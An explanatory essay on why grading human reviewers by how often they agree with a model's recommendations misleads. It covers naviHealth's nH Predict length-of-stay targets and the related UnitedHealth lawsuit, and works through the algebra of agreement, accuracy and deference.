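# Grading human reviewers by their agreement with a model

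## Human review of a model's recommendations

In human review, a model recommends what to do about a case, and a person, the reviewer, makes or confirms the decision. Insurers use it for claims, and online platforms use it for flagged posts. A decision that differs from the model's recommendation is an override. Organisations that use human review need to know how well their reviewers do the job, and some try to find out by counting how often reviewers agree with the model.

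An insurer receives a claim for a water-damaged kitchen. A model reads the file and recommends denial because the damage looks like a slow leak, which the policy excludes. A claims examiner opens the same file, with the recommendation at the top. She looks at the photographs, perhaps phones the policyholder, and then pays or denies the claim. She reviews forty claims a day, and at the end of the quarter her manager has to decide how well she reviews them.

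The insurer employs her because the model makes mistakes and because she can learn things that never reach the model. The phone call is one example. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes physicians who consult a test result that came in minutes ago, while the model has only the medical record, and social workers who weigh what a caller told them about a child.

Legislators have begun to set legal requirements for human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers insurance claims among other decisions, gives people a right to ask for "meaningful human review" of an adverse outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". Under the European Union's AI Act, as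 given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must similarly be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

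Having a human reviewer does not guarantee any of this. TechDispatch (2025), a data-protection briefing on human oversight, lists several wrong assumptions about such systems, including that automation leaves human judgement unaffected and that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises the system. So the manager's question about the examiner is serious, and the natural way to answer it would be to compare her decisions with the correct ones.

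### Why the correct answer is often missing

An organisation's reference standard is whatever it takes as the correct answer when it grades decisions. The term comes from medical testing. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. The FDA acknowledges that a reference standard can be wrong in a non-negligible share of cases. A hospital usually has one, but the insurer in the example may have none when the manager writes the appraisal.

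Evidence about whether a reviewer's decision was right often arrives too late for the reviewer's appraisal. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and the evidence about it the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers notice charges they did not make. It lasts months to years for insurance claims and may last years for some clinical predictions. In most of these cases, a quarterly appraisal would take place well before the evidence arrived.

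In other cases, the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the answer. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how a candidate performs only after hiring. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the case of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant before trial will never observe whether that defendant would have turned up in court. A lender can therefore discover that it made a bad loan, but not that it turned away a good borrower. The same probably holds for the kitchen claim, where a wrongful denial comes to light only if the policyholder fights it.

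Some decisions could not be settled by any event, even in principle, such as whether a post is toxic or an essay deserves a four. They depend on what Guerdan and colleagues call latent constructs, qualities that people reason about but cannot observe directly. Model builders substitute a proxy they can record, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of medical need, or a supervisor's rating in place of job performance. A model can then predict its proxy very well and still be wrong about what the reviewer is trying to decide. Human labels can have this problem too. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on AI assurance in public services, counts an output as correct when it matches a code that a human assigned, and concedes that some of those codes may be wrong.

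An organisation can still create its own reference standard by paying for adjudication, which means deciding the correct answer on a disputed or sampled case by a process that does not rely on the model. Testing companies have long done something similar. ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE, notes that in admissions and licensing tests more than one human rater typically scores each response, and discrepancies are adjudicated if necessary. Human judgement is expensive at scale, however. The National Assessment Program's *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program* reports that Australia's national school tests produce about 900,000 pieces of writing, and that marking them takes several months and a large workforce that must be hired, trained and monitored. An insurer that paid a senior examiner to redo every claim would have little reason to keep paying a junior examiner to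 review the claims first.

Agreement with the model has none of these drawbacks. The model's answer to every case is available on the day of the decision, and comparing it with the examiner's takes one database query. The agreement rate, A, is the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision equals the model's output. If the examiner departs from the model on two of her forty claims, A is 95% for that day. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), from the American educational assessment centre NCIEA, says that measures of agreement between raters are widely used in essay scoring, "perhaps in part because they are easy to understand and apply".

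Grading reviewers by their agreement with a model is attractive in large part because it can cover every decision they make. Call centres give an idea of the scale, although their staff answer customers and do not review recommendations. Supervisors listening in could only sample calls, but Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3% of the people they surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centres work under constant voice recording, typically with software that scores the sentiment of the call. Union representatives told them that the scores can move variable pay by up to 40%.

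### Three ways of grading a person with a model

"Agreement with the model" covers three arrangements that differ in what the reviewer knows and when.

In the simplest version of this grading, the organisation scores the reviewer on whether her decision matches the recommendation she saw. The kitchen examiner reads "deny", decides, and gains a point if she denies or loses one if she doesn't. If she knows about the score, she knows before each decision which choice will raise it.

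A manager can instead give the reviewer a target tied to the model's prediction. This suits models that predict a quantity. Suppose the model estimates that the kitchen will cost $9,000 to repair, and the insurer expects its examiners to keep their settlements, on average, within a few per cent of the estimates. An examiner can then depart from the model on one claim, but she has to make up the difference on others. According to press accounts, naviHealth, which managed nursing-home stays for health insurers, set its staff a target of this kind. With a target, unlike a score, reviewers know in advance how far the organisation will let them depart from the model.

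Under the third arrangement, a second model decides the finished case again, and the examiner is graded against its answer. She may never see that answer, so she cannot copy it, and the procedure looks much more like a second opinion. In *The rise of the bot boss*, Hill (2026) quotes the information-systems researcher Jason Thatcher on the spread of software that provides "oversight, quality assurance or monitoring functions" over human experts. The value of the second opinion depends on whether the judges' errors are independent, meaning that they coincide no more often than they would by chance. Two models that learned from the same old claims may well make the same mistake about a kitchen. *Beyond accuracy* cautions that all the configurations it tested came from one model family, so their agreement with one another is not independent evidence.

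An annual study in West Virginia shows how easily a model becomes the standard for judging human reviewers. The West Virginia Department of Education (2018) had 45 educators score student essays that its scoring engine had also scored, with two people rating each live essay independently. The department wanted to correct what it regarded as a misperception, that machine scores are not comparable to hand scores. That purpose calls for testing the engine against the human scores. Yet the first research question asked how closely the human raters were calibrated to the engine after their training, which makes the engine the standard. The same table of scores can serve both purposes, but a reader can't tell from it whether to believe the humans or the engine when they differ.

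All three arrangements are also affected by the rule that decides which cases people review. In the Texas state tests, an engine scores written answers and sends the ones it scored with low confidence to human scorers. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* found that the engine did poorly on those answers. The agency takes this as a sign that the routing works, and it probably does. But if an insurer routed its claims the same way, an examiner who received only the doubtful ones would disagree with the model more often than an equally skilled colleague who received a random selection.

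Many organisations also keep reviewers' decisions after the appraisal as training labels, the answers attached to past cases from which a model learns. The examiner's verdict on the kitchen may therefore help shape the next model's recommendations.

### Accuracy, reliability and compliance

A manager who reads "95% agreement" may take it as a measure of accuracy (being right, as judged by the reference standard), reliability (giving the same answer as another judge of the same case), or compliance (following an instruction).

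Two judges who make the same mistake will agree without being accurate. The FDA warns that "Two tests could agree and both be wrong", and that agreement will be poor if a new test is better than the one it is compared with. Sensitivity and specificity are the usual measures of how well a test detects a condition and how well it rules one out. The FDA says a manufacturer that has compared its test with something short of a reference standard should instead report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". These are calculated the same way, but the different names are meant to prevent readers from mistaking agreement for accuracy. The FDA does not object to measuring agreement when nothing better exists, and an insurer could reasonably take the same view of its examiners, provided it also called the result agreement rather than accuracy.

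Complying with a model's recommendations is different from being accurate. An insurer might tell its examiners to follow the recommendation unless the file contains evidence that the model has not seen. It could have decent reasons, such as wanting similar claims to end in similar ways. But when the model is wrong and the file contains no new evidence, an examiner who follows this rule is fully compliant and also wrong.

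*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that people who follow a model equally often can differ widely in how many decisions they get right. In its example, a model makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person follows seven of the ten, an agreement rate of 70%. If the person overrides the three wrong recommendations, all ten final decisions are right. If the person instead overrides three correct ones, they also follow the three wrong ones, and only four decisions are right.

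The insurer therefore wants its examiner to rely on the model selectively. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. The insurer can't count either because it doesn't know which recommendations were right.

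When an examiner denies a claim that the model recommended denying, she may have studied the file and reached the same view, or she may have accepted the recommendation without studying it. Some experiments record the person's own decision before showing the advice, so that researchers can see whether she switches. Even then, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the first decision already matched the advice. In ordinary claims work, examiners seldom make a decision before seeing the model's recommendation.

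The manager sees only the examiner's agreement rate, which depends on three quantities. Model accuracy, m, is the share of cases in which the model's output is correct. Reviewer accuracy, r, is the share she would decide correctly on her own judgement. The deference share, d, is the share in which she adopts the recommendation without judging the case.

Suppose one examiner at an insurer agrees with the model on 97% of claims, and a colleague with a similar queue agrees on 88%. The first may be an excellent judge working with an excellent model, or may have stopped opening the files. The second may be careless, or may be the only examiner who catches the model's mistakes about slow leaks. Their manager can't distinguish between these possibilities from the agreement rates alone.

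## Documented cases of staff held to a model's output

The fullest public account of a company holding its staff to a model's output comes from American health insurance. Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65, lets private insurers provide its benefits through Medicare Advantage plans. Members who leave hospital after a stroke or a broken hip often need weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer pays for as long as they meet Medicare's criteria. Several insurers hired naviHealth to manage these stays. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

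Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health-news outlet, reported on naviHealth's staff targets in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their stories. That November, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured a leg and ankle at 91. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. NaviHealth managers have given sworn statements in the lawsuit, but as of September 2026 the court had not ruled on how the company used its model.

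### What nH Predict estimates, and who decides

The model, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will spend in the nursing facility. An employee enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, and the software compares these details with a database of six million earlier patients. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, the estimate was 16.6 days. The model also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, lists these outputs in a sworn declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

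An estimate like this describes how long similar patients stayed, but Medicare coverage depends on whether this patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that only a facility can practically provide. Length of stay is only a proxy for the care someone needs. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that it also depends on whether the patient has family support, an accessible home and the money to pay. If a patient went home on day 12 because the money ran out, the database contains a 12-day stay.

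Two groups of naviHealth employees handle a patient's stay. Care coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, are mostly nurses and therapists. They collect the medical records, run the model and talk to the patient and the facility. They may approve more care but may not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that Medicare's criteria cover the care, the case goes to a medical director, a physician who can end the coverage. Druga says about 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and Andrea Vogler, who oversees the physicians' training, says there are about 122 medical directors.

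nH Predict therefore doesn't recommend "pay" or "deny" in the way the kitchen examiner's model does. The nearest thing to an override is a coordinator's decision to approve care beyond the predicted date.

### From 3% to 1%

In 2022, naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the model predicted, according to confidential documents that STAT obtained. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. A document setting out a case manager's performance goals for the year listed a variance of "<1% overall". A presentation to a larger group of staff also included the new target, with a monthly breakdown of case managers' results against it.

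naviHealth calculated the variance over all of a case manager's patients together. If the model allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay no more than 101 days in total. This is a measure of closeness to a predicted number, and it can come apart from the agreement rate in both directions. A case manager who matched the prediction exactly for nine patients, and approved five extra days for the tenth, would agree with the model 90% of the time and miss the target. Another whose patients all stayed either five days too long or five days too short, in equal numbers, would never agree with the model and would meet it.

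The target also seems to have mainly restricted stays that were longer than predicted. STAT's example has a ceiling of 101 days and mentions no floor, so a case manager whose patients all left early would presumably have met the target. The 2023 figure included "short stays", which occur when a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. If one of the ten patients returned to hospital after three of ten predicted days, the target would become easier to meet, because the other nine could use 98 days between them instead of 91. The 2022 document didn't mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, the move from 3% to 1% tightened the target by less than it appears to.

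A 1% margin is very narrow for something as variable as recovery from a stroke. Suppose, generously, that nH Predict is right on average, and that the stay each patient really needs differs from the prediction with a standard deviation of 40% (a figure invented for this example). A case manager sees 400 patients in a year and decides every case correctly. If the patients' deviations are independent and their predicted stays are about equally long, the deviations partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of her yearly total is 40% divided by the square root of 400, or 2%. By chance alone, she would exceed the prediction by more than 3% in about one year out of fifteen, and by more than 1% in nearly one year out of three. With fewer patients, or over a single month, she would miss the target more often. She could protect herself against this only by ending some stays earlier than she thinks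 right.

### What happened to staff who missed the target

A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several metrics used to assess employees. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons if a case manager missed the target, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge anyone's performance by it alone.

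Some former employees told STAT that managers pushed back when they tried to extend care past the predicted date, and questioned whether employees who repeatedly did so needed retraining. For its story about the 1% target, STAT spoke to three former case managers, two of them anonymously. They said missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

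The third, Amber Lynch, is the only named person in this reporting who lost a job in connection with the target. Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth dismissed her in spring 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. The company had first put her on a performance plan. Her account doesn't show that missing the length-of-stay goal would have been enough for dismissal without the late paperwork.

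STAT had reported that employees risked discipline, but the plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that employees who deviate from the model's projections "are disciplined and terminated", regardless of whether the patient needs more care. They cite STAT's article for this claim and for the 1% target. They later repeat the allegation "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. The complaint is therefore not independent evidence that employees were disciplined.

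### How a forecast becomes a standard

Several former naviHealth employees liked the model. They told STAT that it helped them understand a patient's condition and likely needs, and that the problem was how the company used it. One former case manager said that before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the prediction was a tool for anticipating how long a patient would stay, but afterwards "it became a tool that you'd better make it happen".

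When a company turns a forecast into a target, people treat the gap between prediction and outcome differently. Suppose nH Predict estimates that a patient will need 17 days of care, and the patient needs 24. If the estimate is only a forecast, it was off by a week, and somebody might want to find out why. Once the company makes 17 days the target, the extra week counts against the case manager. The patient may have needed longer because of an infection that began after the estimate, or because the family can't manage an intravenous drip at home. The variance figure doesn't include these reasons, although a supervisor who asks may still learn them.

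The standard can also make the forecast come true. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, many patients will leave that day, and their recorded stays will match the prediction. Those records may later be used to train the model. Anyone who compared predicted and actual stays would then find the model very accurate.

In a training document, naviHealth told its case managers how to respond if a nurse at a nursing home argued that a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to say, in part, that the projections rested on a comparison with similar patients around the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the purpose was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. That is a reasonable aim, but the question also puts the burden of proof on whoever disagrees with the model. This would make more sense if anyone had shown that the model was usually right about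 what patients need. naviHealth had published no study of the model's real-world performance when STAT reported on it.

naviHealth did have access to a judgement that didn't come from its model. Patients can appeal a denial to an outside contractor that works for Medicare, and the contractor's decision is a form of adjudication. A company that wanted to know which of its case managers judged well could have looked at who won these appeals. According to Lynch, her supervisor instead complained about how many there were. The company told STAT that it asked about appeals in order to understand patients' unresolved problems and improve its service.

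The federal agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use software to help predict a patient's length of stay but can't end the patient's care based on the prediction alone.

### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a planning aid. Knowing roughly when a patient will go home gives a coordinator time to arrange home care or order safety equipment. Coordinators also use the prediction to help schedule their next review of the case, although Druga swears that they remain responsible for the schedule and set it by their own clinical judgement. However, STAT's sources say that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected.

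The company's main defence is that only physicians deny coverage. Its lawyers write in the memorandum that the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each individual "without relying on nH Predict". They cite Druga's declaration, which doesn't contain those words. Druga swears that naviHealth doesn't use the model or its reports to deny care, and that only medical directors make such decisions, based on Medicare's criteria. Druga discloses that from 2019 until May 2023, staff who reviewed requests for admission to a nursing facility ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request to a physician. The lawyers maintain that the physicians never relied on the model to deny those requests.

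Records obtained by STAT show that at least one physician cited a prediction. Two days before Frances Walter's insurer cut off payment in 2019, a naviHealth medical director mentioned the model's 16.6-day estimate while asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth was not Walter's insurer and didn't yet own naviHealth. This case doesn't show how often physicians considered the model's estimates, or whether this physician would have decided differently without the estimate.

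UnitedHealth also argues that the coordinators' targets are irrelevant to the case because coordinators can't deny care, so their metrics could hardly show that medical directors relied on the model. This is a fair point about the physicians, but it leaves out how cases reach them. For example, two coordinators might have identical patients on day 17. One approves another week, and no physician gets involved. The other is already over her target and refers the case. The medical director may never look at the prediction, apply Medicare's criteria in good faith, and end coverage in a borderline case that another reviewer would have let continue. The target could therefore have affected which patients faced a denial even if everything UnitedHealth says about its physicians is true. The coordinators' records would probably show whether it did.

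### What the court has decided so far

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law preempts them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make decisions on claims. A trial on that question might not settle whether the 1% target was a good way to manage coordinators, or how it affected their judgement.

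The plaintiffs then asked for naviHealth's records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff. UnitedHealth offered the criteria for medical directors only. In its *Order* of 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to open the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees, but called documents about care coordinators "directly relevant" to the claims. It ordered UnitedHealth to produce the evaluation, pay and discipline records of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care, going back to November 2017. The records start well before naviHealth began managing stays for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, so the plaintiffs can look for changes in how the company treated its staff.

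The ruling concerned access to evidence, and the court expressly left for later whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage. To explain why older documents were relevant, the court cited a Senate investigation, which it described as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the insurer began using the company naviHealth and the model. That increase can't show whether naviHealth or the model caused it, let alone what a staff target contributed.

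The records may be less informative than the plaintiffs hope. Julie Karger, a personnel director at UnitedHealth, swears that personnel files do not include managers' notes, that they generally leave out informal reprimands and discussion of why someone was dismissed, and that standardised codes give the reason only in very general terms. If so, a file like Lynch's might not show how much the length-of-stay target mattered.

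The plaintiffs also won't receive the data, rules or source code behind nH Predict, because the court found them irrelevant to the contract claims. This makes the lawsuit less likely to establish how accurate the model is. The plaintiffs claim a "90% error rate", but Potter explains that this figure is based on the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. It doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal tests a denial, not a predicted number of days. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they cite a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. For Medicare Advantage, Potter reports that about 12% of denied authorisation requests were appealed in 2023, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures justify concern about the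 denials, but they don't show how accurate nH Predict is.

Since March, the parties have argued mostly about timing and money. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave UnitedHealth more time to hand over the records, without objection from the plaintiffs, in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that the deadline moved from 30 March to 29 April. In August, UnitedHealth sought to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs opposed this in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), which covers pricing and delay but not the staff targets. The court allowed the defence on 1 September and moved the deadline for the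 plaintiffs' expert disclosures to 14 October, according to its docket entry in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026). The court has yet to decide whether the case can proceed as a class action. The public is unlikely to see much of the coordinators' files unless one side uses them in a public filing or at trial.

### Data workers and other possible cases

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used naviHealth and faces a class action based on facts that Potter calls nearly identical. Because both lawsuits concern the same model, the Humana case adds little evidence that other companies set such targets.

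Data work is probably the most likely place to find more examples. Data workers label images or rate a chatbot's answers so that developers can train and test their models. Companies commonly check this work by mixing in test items whose answers they already have, or by comparing workers with one another. If a model rather than a person supplied the answers to the test items, the company is grading workers against a model, and they may have no way of knowing. Some labelling software also displays a model's suggested label for workers to confirm or correct. Workers graded on how often they keep the suggestion would be in the same position as the kitchen examiner.

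Data workers could plausibly be graded by their agreement with a model, but a documented instance is hard to find. STAT's documents on naviHealth's case managers gave the numerical target, the model it referred to and the job that depended on it. No public record seems to give all three for data workers. Related cases don't document the practice either. Software that scores call-centre staff usually judges the conversation itself and doesn't compare the worker's decision with a model's. The West Virginia essay study was meant to defend the scoring engine, not to evaluate the raters.

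Most of the public record therefore concerns one company, naviHealth, and the evidence about how its target affected people comes from a few former employees. The small number of documented cases is weak evidence that the practice is rare. The naviHealth target became public because former staff talked to reporters, the reporters obtained internal documents, and the patients had insurance contracts they could sue under. Data workers often sign confidentiality agreements, and a person harmed by a wrong label will rarely learn that the label exists.

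## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

naviHealth's target was a number of days. An agreement rate is simpler to analyse, because a yes/no decision either matches the recommendation or doesn't. Suppose an insurer grades its claims examiners by agreement, and somebody other than the manager knows the right answer to every claim. That person can compare each examiner's score with how well she actually did.

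### A thousand claims

The model is right on 90% of claims (m = 0.90), and the examiner's own judgement is right on 95% (r = 0.95). Assume for now that she judges every claim herself and that her errors are independent of the model's, so she is as likely to be right about a claim the model got wrong as about any other. She and the model agree when both are right, which has probability rm, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − m). The agreement rate is therefore:

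A = rm + (1 − r)(1 − m)

The second term assumes only two possible answers. If both judges are wrong about whether to pay a claim, they must have given the same answer, but they can be wrong about the size of a settlement in different ways. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the same formula to compare people with image-recognition networks. It is unrelated to the public-services experiment of the same name.

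Over 1,000 claims, the expected results are:

| | Examiner right | Examiner wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 (agree) | 45 (override adds an error) | 900 |
| Model wrong | 95 (override corrects an error) | 5 (agree) | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The examiner agreed with the model on 860 of 1,000 claims, so she scored 86%. Of her 140 overrides, 95 corrected the model and 45 were errors. A manager who treated the model as the correct answer would count all 140 as errors, and would miss the five she made by accepting the model's wrong decisions. Her review cut the insurer's wrong decisions from 100 to 50.

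If an insurer's model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, a perfect examiner would override those 100 and score 90% on agreement, while an examiner who accepted every recommendation without opening a file would score 100%. The insurer's decisions would then be no more accurate than with no examiner.

### What the score gets right

The same formula gives the best argument for using the score. It can also be written as:

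A = (1 − m) + (2m − 1)r

If the model is right more than half the time, 2m − 1 is positive, so a more accurate examiner gets a higher score. With m at 0.90, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.8 points of agreement. An examiner who is right on 80% of claims would score 74%, below her colleague's 86%. The manager would misjudge how many errors each made but still rank them correctly.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a similar result for training labels. Accuracy measured against partly wrong labels can still be a sound guide to true accuracy if, among cases with the same correct answer, the label errors don't depend on the details of the case. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, rejects raw overlap as a measure of whether two judges make the same mistakes because overlap "mostly restates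 accuracy". For example, two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time agree 90.5% of the time. But this link between overlap and accuracy is useful to a manager who wants to know how accurate her examiners are.

It is plausible that a person and a model make independent errors when the person can't see the model's answer. Geirhos and colleagues had people and neural networks identify the same altered pictures. For line drawings, and for objects overlaid with another object's texture, people and networks made mistakes on the same pictures hardly more often than expected by chance. This result may not apply to a claims examiner, because the study used image networks from 2020 or earlier and the examiner reads the model's recommendation before she decides.

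The ranking also depends on the examiners having similar claims. If our examiner moved to a queue where the model was right only 80% of the time, her score would fall from 86% to 77% with no change in her judgement. If the insurer sent people only the claims that were hardest for the model, the model could be wrong more often than right, and better examiners would then score lower than worse ones. The mix of cases can change the agreement rate even if both judges perform as well as before on each kind of case. In a worked example from the FDA, reducing the share of patients who have a condition from 23% to 7% raises the agreement between two unchanged tests from 95.9% to 97.5%.

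### When the examiner and the model make the same mistakes

Now suppose a second examiner learned the job from the same old files the insurer used to train the model. He judges every claim himself, but like the model, he tends to mistake burst pipes for slow leaks. He corrects only 40 of the model's 100 errors and adds 10 of his own, leaving 70 wrong decisions, compared with the first examiner's 50. Because he overrode the model only 50 times, his agreement rate is 95%, while hers is 86%.

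The formula for independent errors fails here because it leaves out a term. Let C be the share of claims that both judges get right, minus the share rm that independence would predict. The full expression is:

A = rm + (1 − r)(1 − m) + 2C

For the second examiner, C is 0.053, which adds more than ten points to his score. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives a related result. When labels are wrong more often on some cases than on others, the gap between measured and true error depends partly on whether the classifier also does worse on those cases. Hard claims are hard for both examiners and the model, so their errors are likely to overlap somewhat even when the examiners never copy.

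A manager who knew the model's accuracy, m, could sometimes tell that an examiner's errors weren't independent of the model's. If they were independent and the model was right more than half the time, her expected agreement rate couldn't exceed m, because a perfect examiner would score m. So if the model is right on 90% of claims and she scores 95% over a long period, her errors are not independent. But the score can't show whether she shares the model's blind spots or has stopped reading the files.

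### What happens when the examiner defers

An examiner who adopts some recommendations without judging the claims agrees with the model on all of those. Let d be her deference share, and let A be her agreement rate on the claims that she does judge. If she picks the claims to skip more or less at random, then:

- her score is d + (1 − d)A
- the accuracy of her final decisions is dm + (1 − d)r

Deferring more to the model raises a reviewer's score unless she already agrees with it about everything. It lowers her accuracy exactly when her own judgement is better than the model's (r > m). If our first examiner starts accepting half of the recommendations unread, her score rises from 86% to 93%, but her accuracy falls from 95% to 92.5%, and the insurer loses half of the accuracy her review was adding.

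Examiners of very different quality can reach that same 93%:

| Accuracy of own judgement | Share of claims accepted unjudged | Agreement rate | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 93% | 97% |
| 95% | 50% | 93% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 73% | 93% | 87% |

Deference to the model can also rank a worse examiner above a better one. An examiner who reads every file and is right on 95% of them agrees with the model 86% of the time. An examiner who accepts the model's answer on half of the claims without reading the files, and is right on only 80% of the rest, agrees with it 87% of the time, although only 85% of his final decisions are correct.

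For this weaker examiner, however, deferring improves the decisions. He would be right on 80% of claims if he judged them all himself, and on 90% if he judged none. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that put real people in roughly this position. The AI's advice was correct on 75% of trials, so participants would have been right on 75% by following it every time. Instead, they followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice on 61.8% to 66.9% of trials, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. A manager who saw agreement and accuracy rise together in such an experiment might think that people's judgement had improved, when they had only become more willing to follow. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes it as mere compliance when people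 get better results by accepting everything from an accurate system.

A sensible examiner also chooses which claims to skip. She might accept small, routine claims unread because she knows the model rarely gets them wrong. Suppose these make up half of her queue, and the model is right on 99% of them and 81% of the rest. If she would be right on 95% of either kind, skipping the routine half raises her accuracy from 95% to 97%. The rule about r and m still holds, but it must use the values for the claims she skips. A high deference share therefore doesn't prove bad work. To find out whether it is doing harm, the insurer would have to know how accurate the model is on the claims nobody reads.

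### A limit that holds however the errors are related

The results so far have depended on assumptions about the examiner's errors, but one useful result doesn't. From here on, r is the accuracy of the decisions she made, including any she copied.

Every override of a yes/no recommendation either corrects an error or adds one. Let c be the share of all claims on which she corrects the model, and b the share on which she overrides a correct recommendation. Her disagreement rate is the sum of the two, and the change in accuracy is the difference:

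1 − A = c + b

r − m = c − b

In the running example, c is 9.5% and b is 4.5%. Their sum is the 14% disagreement the manager sees, and their difference is the five points of accuracy the insurer gained. Since neither share can be negative, their difference can't be larger than their sum, so r and m differ by at most 1 − A. Geirhos and colleagues give the same limit in an appendix, stated as the maximum possible agreement between two judges of known accuracy.

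An agreement rate of 98% shows that the examiner's accuracy is within two percentage points of the model's, but not whether it is higher or lower. Her review can't have added more than two points. If the model is wrong on 100 claims in 1,000, she corrected at most 20 of them and let at least 80 through. An insurer that made 98% a target would be setting the same limit on the accuracy review could add, apart from any effect on her behaviour. The limit is on the number of errors corrected, not their severity, so review could still be worth paying for if those 20 claims were the ones that would have ruined somebody.

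The two equations also imply that c is larger than b whenever review improves accuracy. Most overrides are then correct, so a manager who counts overrides as errors will be wrong about most of them.

An example in the FDA guidance shows how misleading an agreement rate can be. It compares a new test with an older, imperfect one on 220 patients whose true condition is known. The tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%, but both are wrong on seven of them. The new test is right on eight of the nine patients where they disagree. A laboratory that graded the new test against the older one would count nine errors, close to the true total of eight, but only one of those nine would be a real error, and the laboratory would miss the other seven.

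When a new test agrees poorly with the test it is compared with, either one could be wrong, and the FDA writes that "there is no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation." The agency recommends reporting the full two-by-two table, along with separate agreement rates for positive and negative results. In another of the FDA's examples, two tests have the same overall agreement of 96.5%, but one matches 67.8% of the comparison test's positive results and the other matches 97.6%. An insurer could likewise report how often each examiner accepts recommended denials and how often she accepts recommended payments. These rates would show the manager whether an examiner overrides recommendations mostly in one direction, but not whether she is right to do so.

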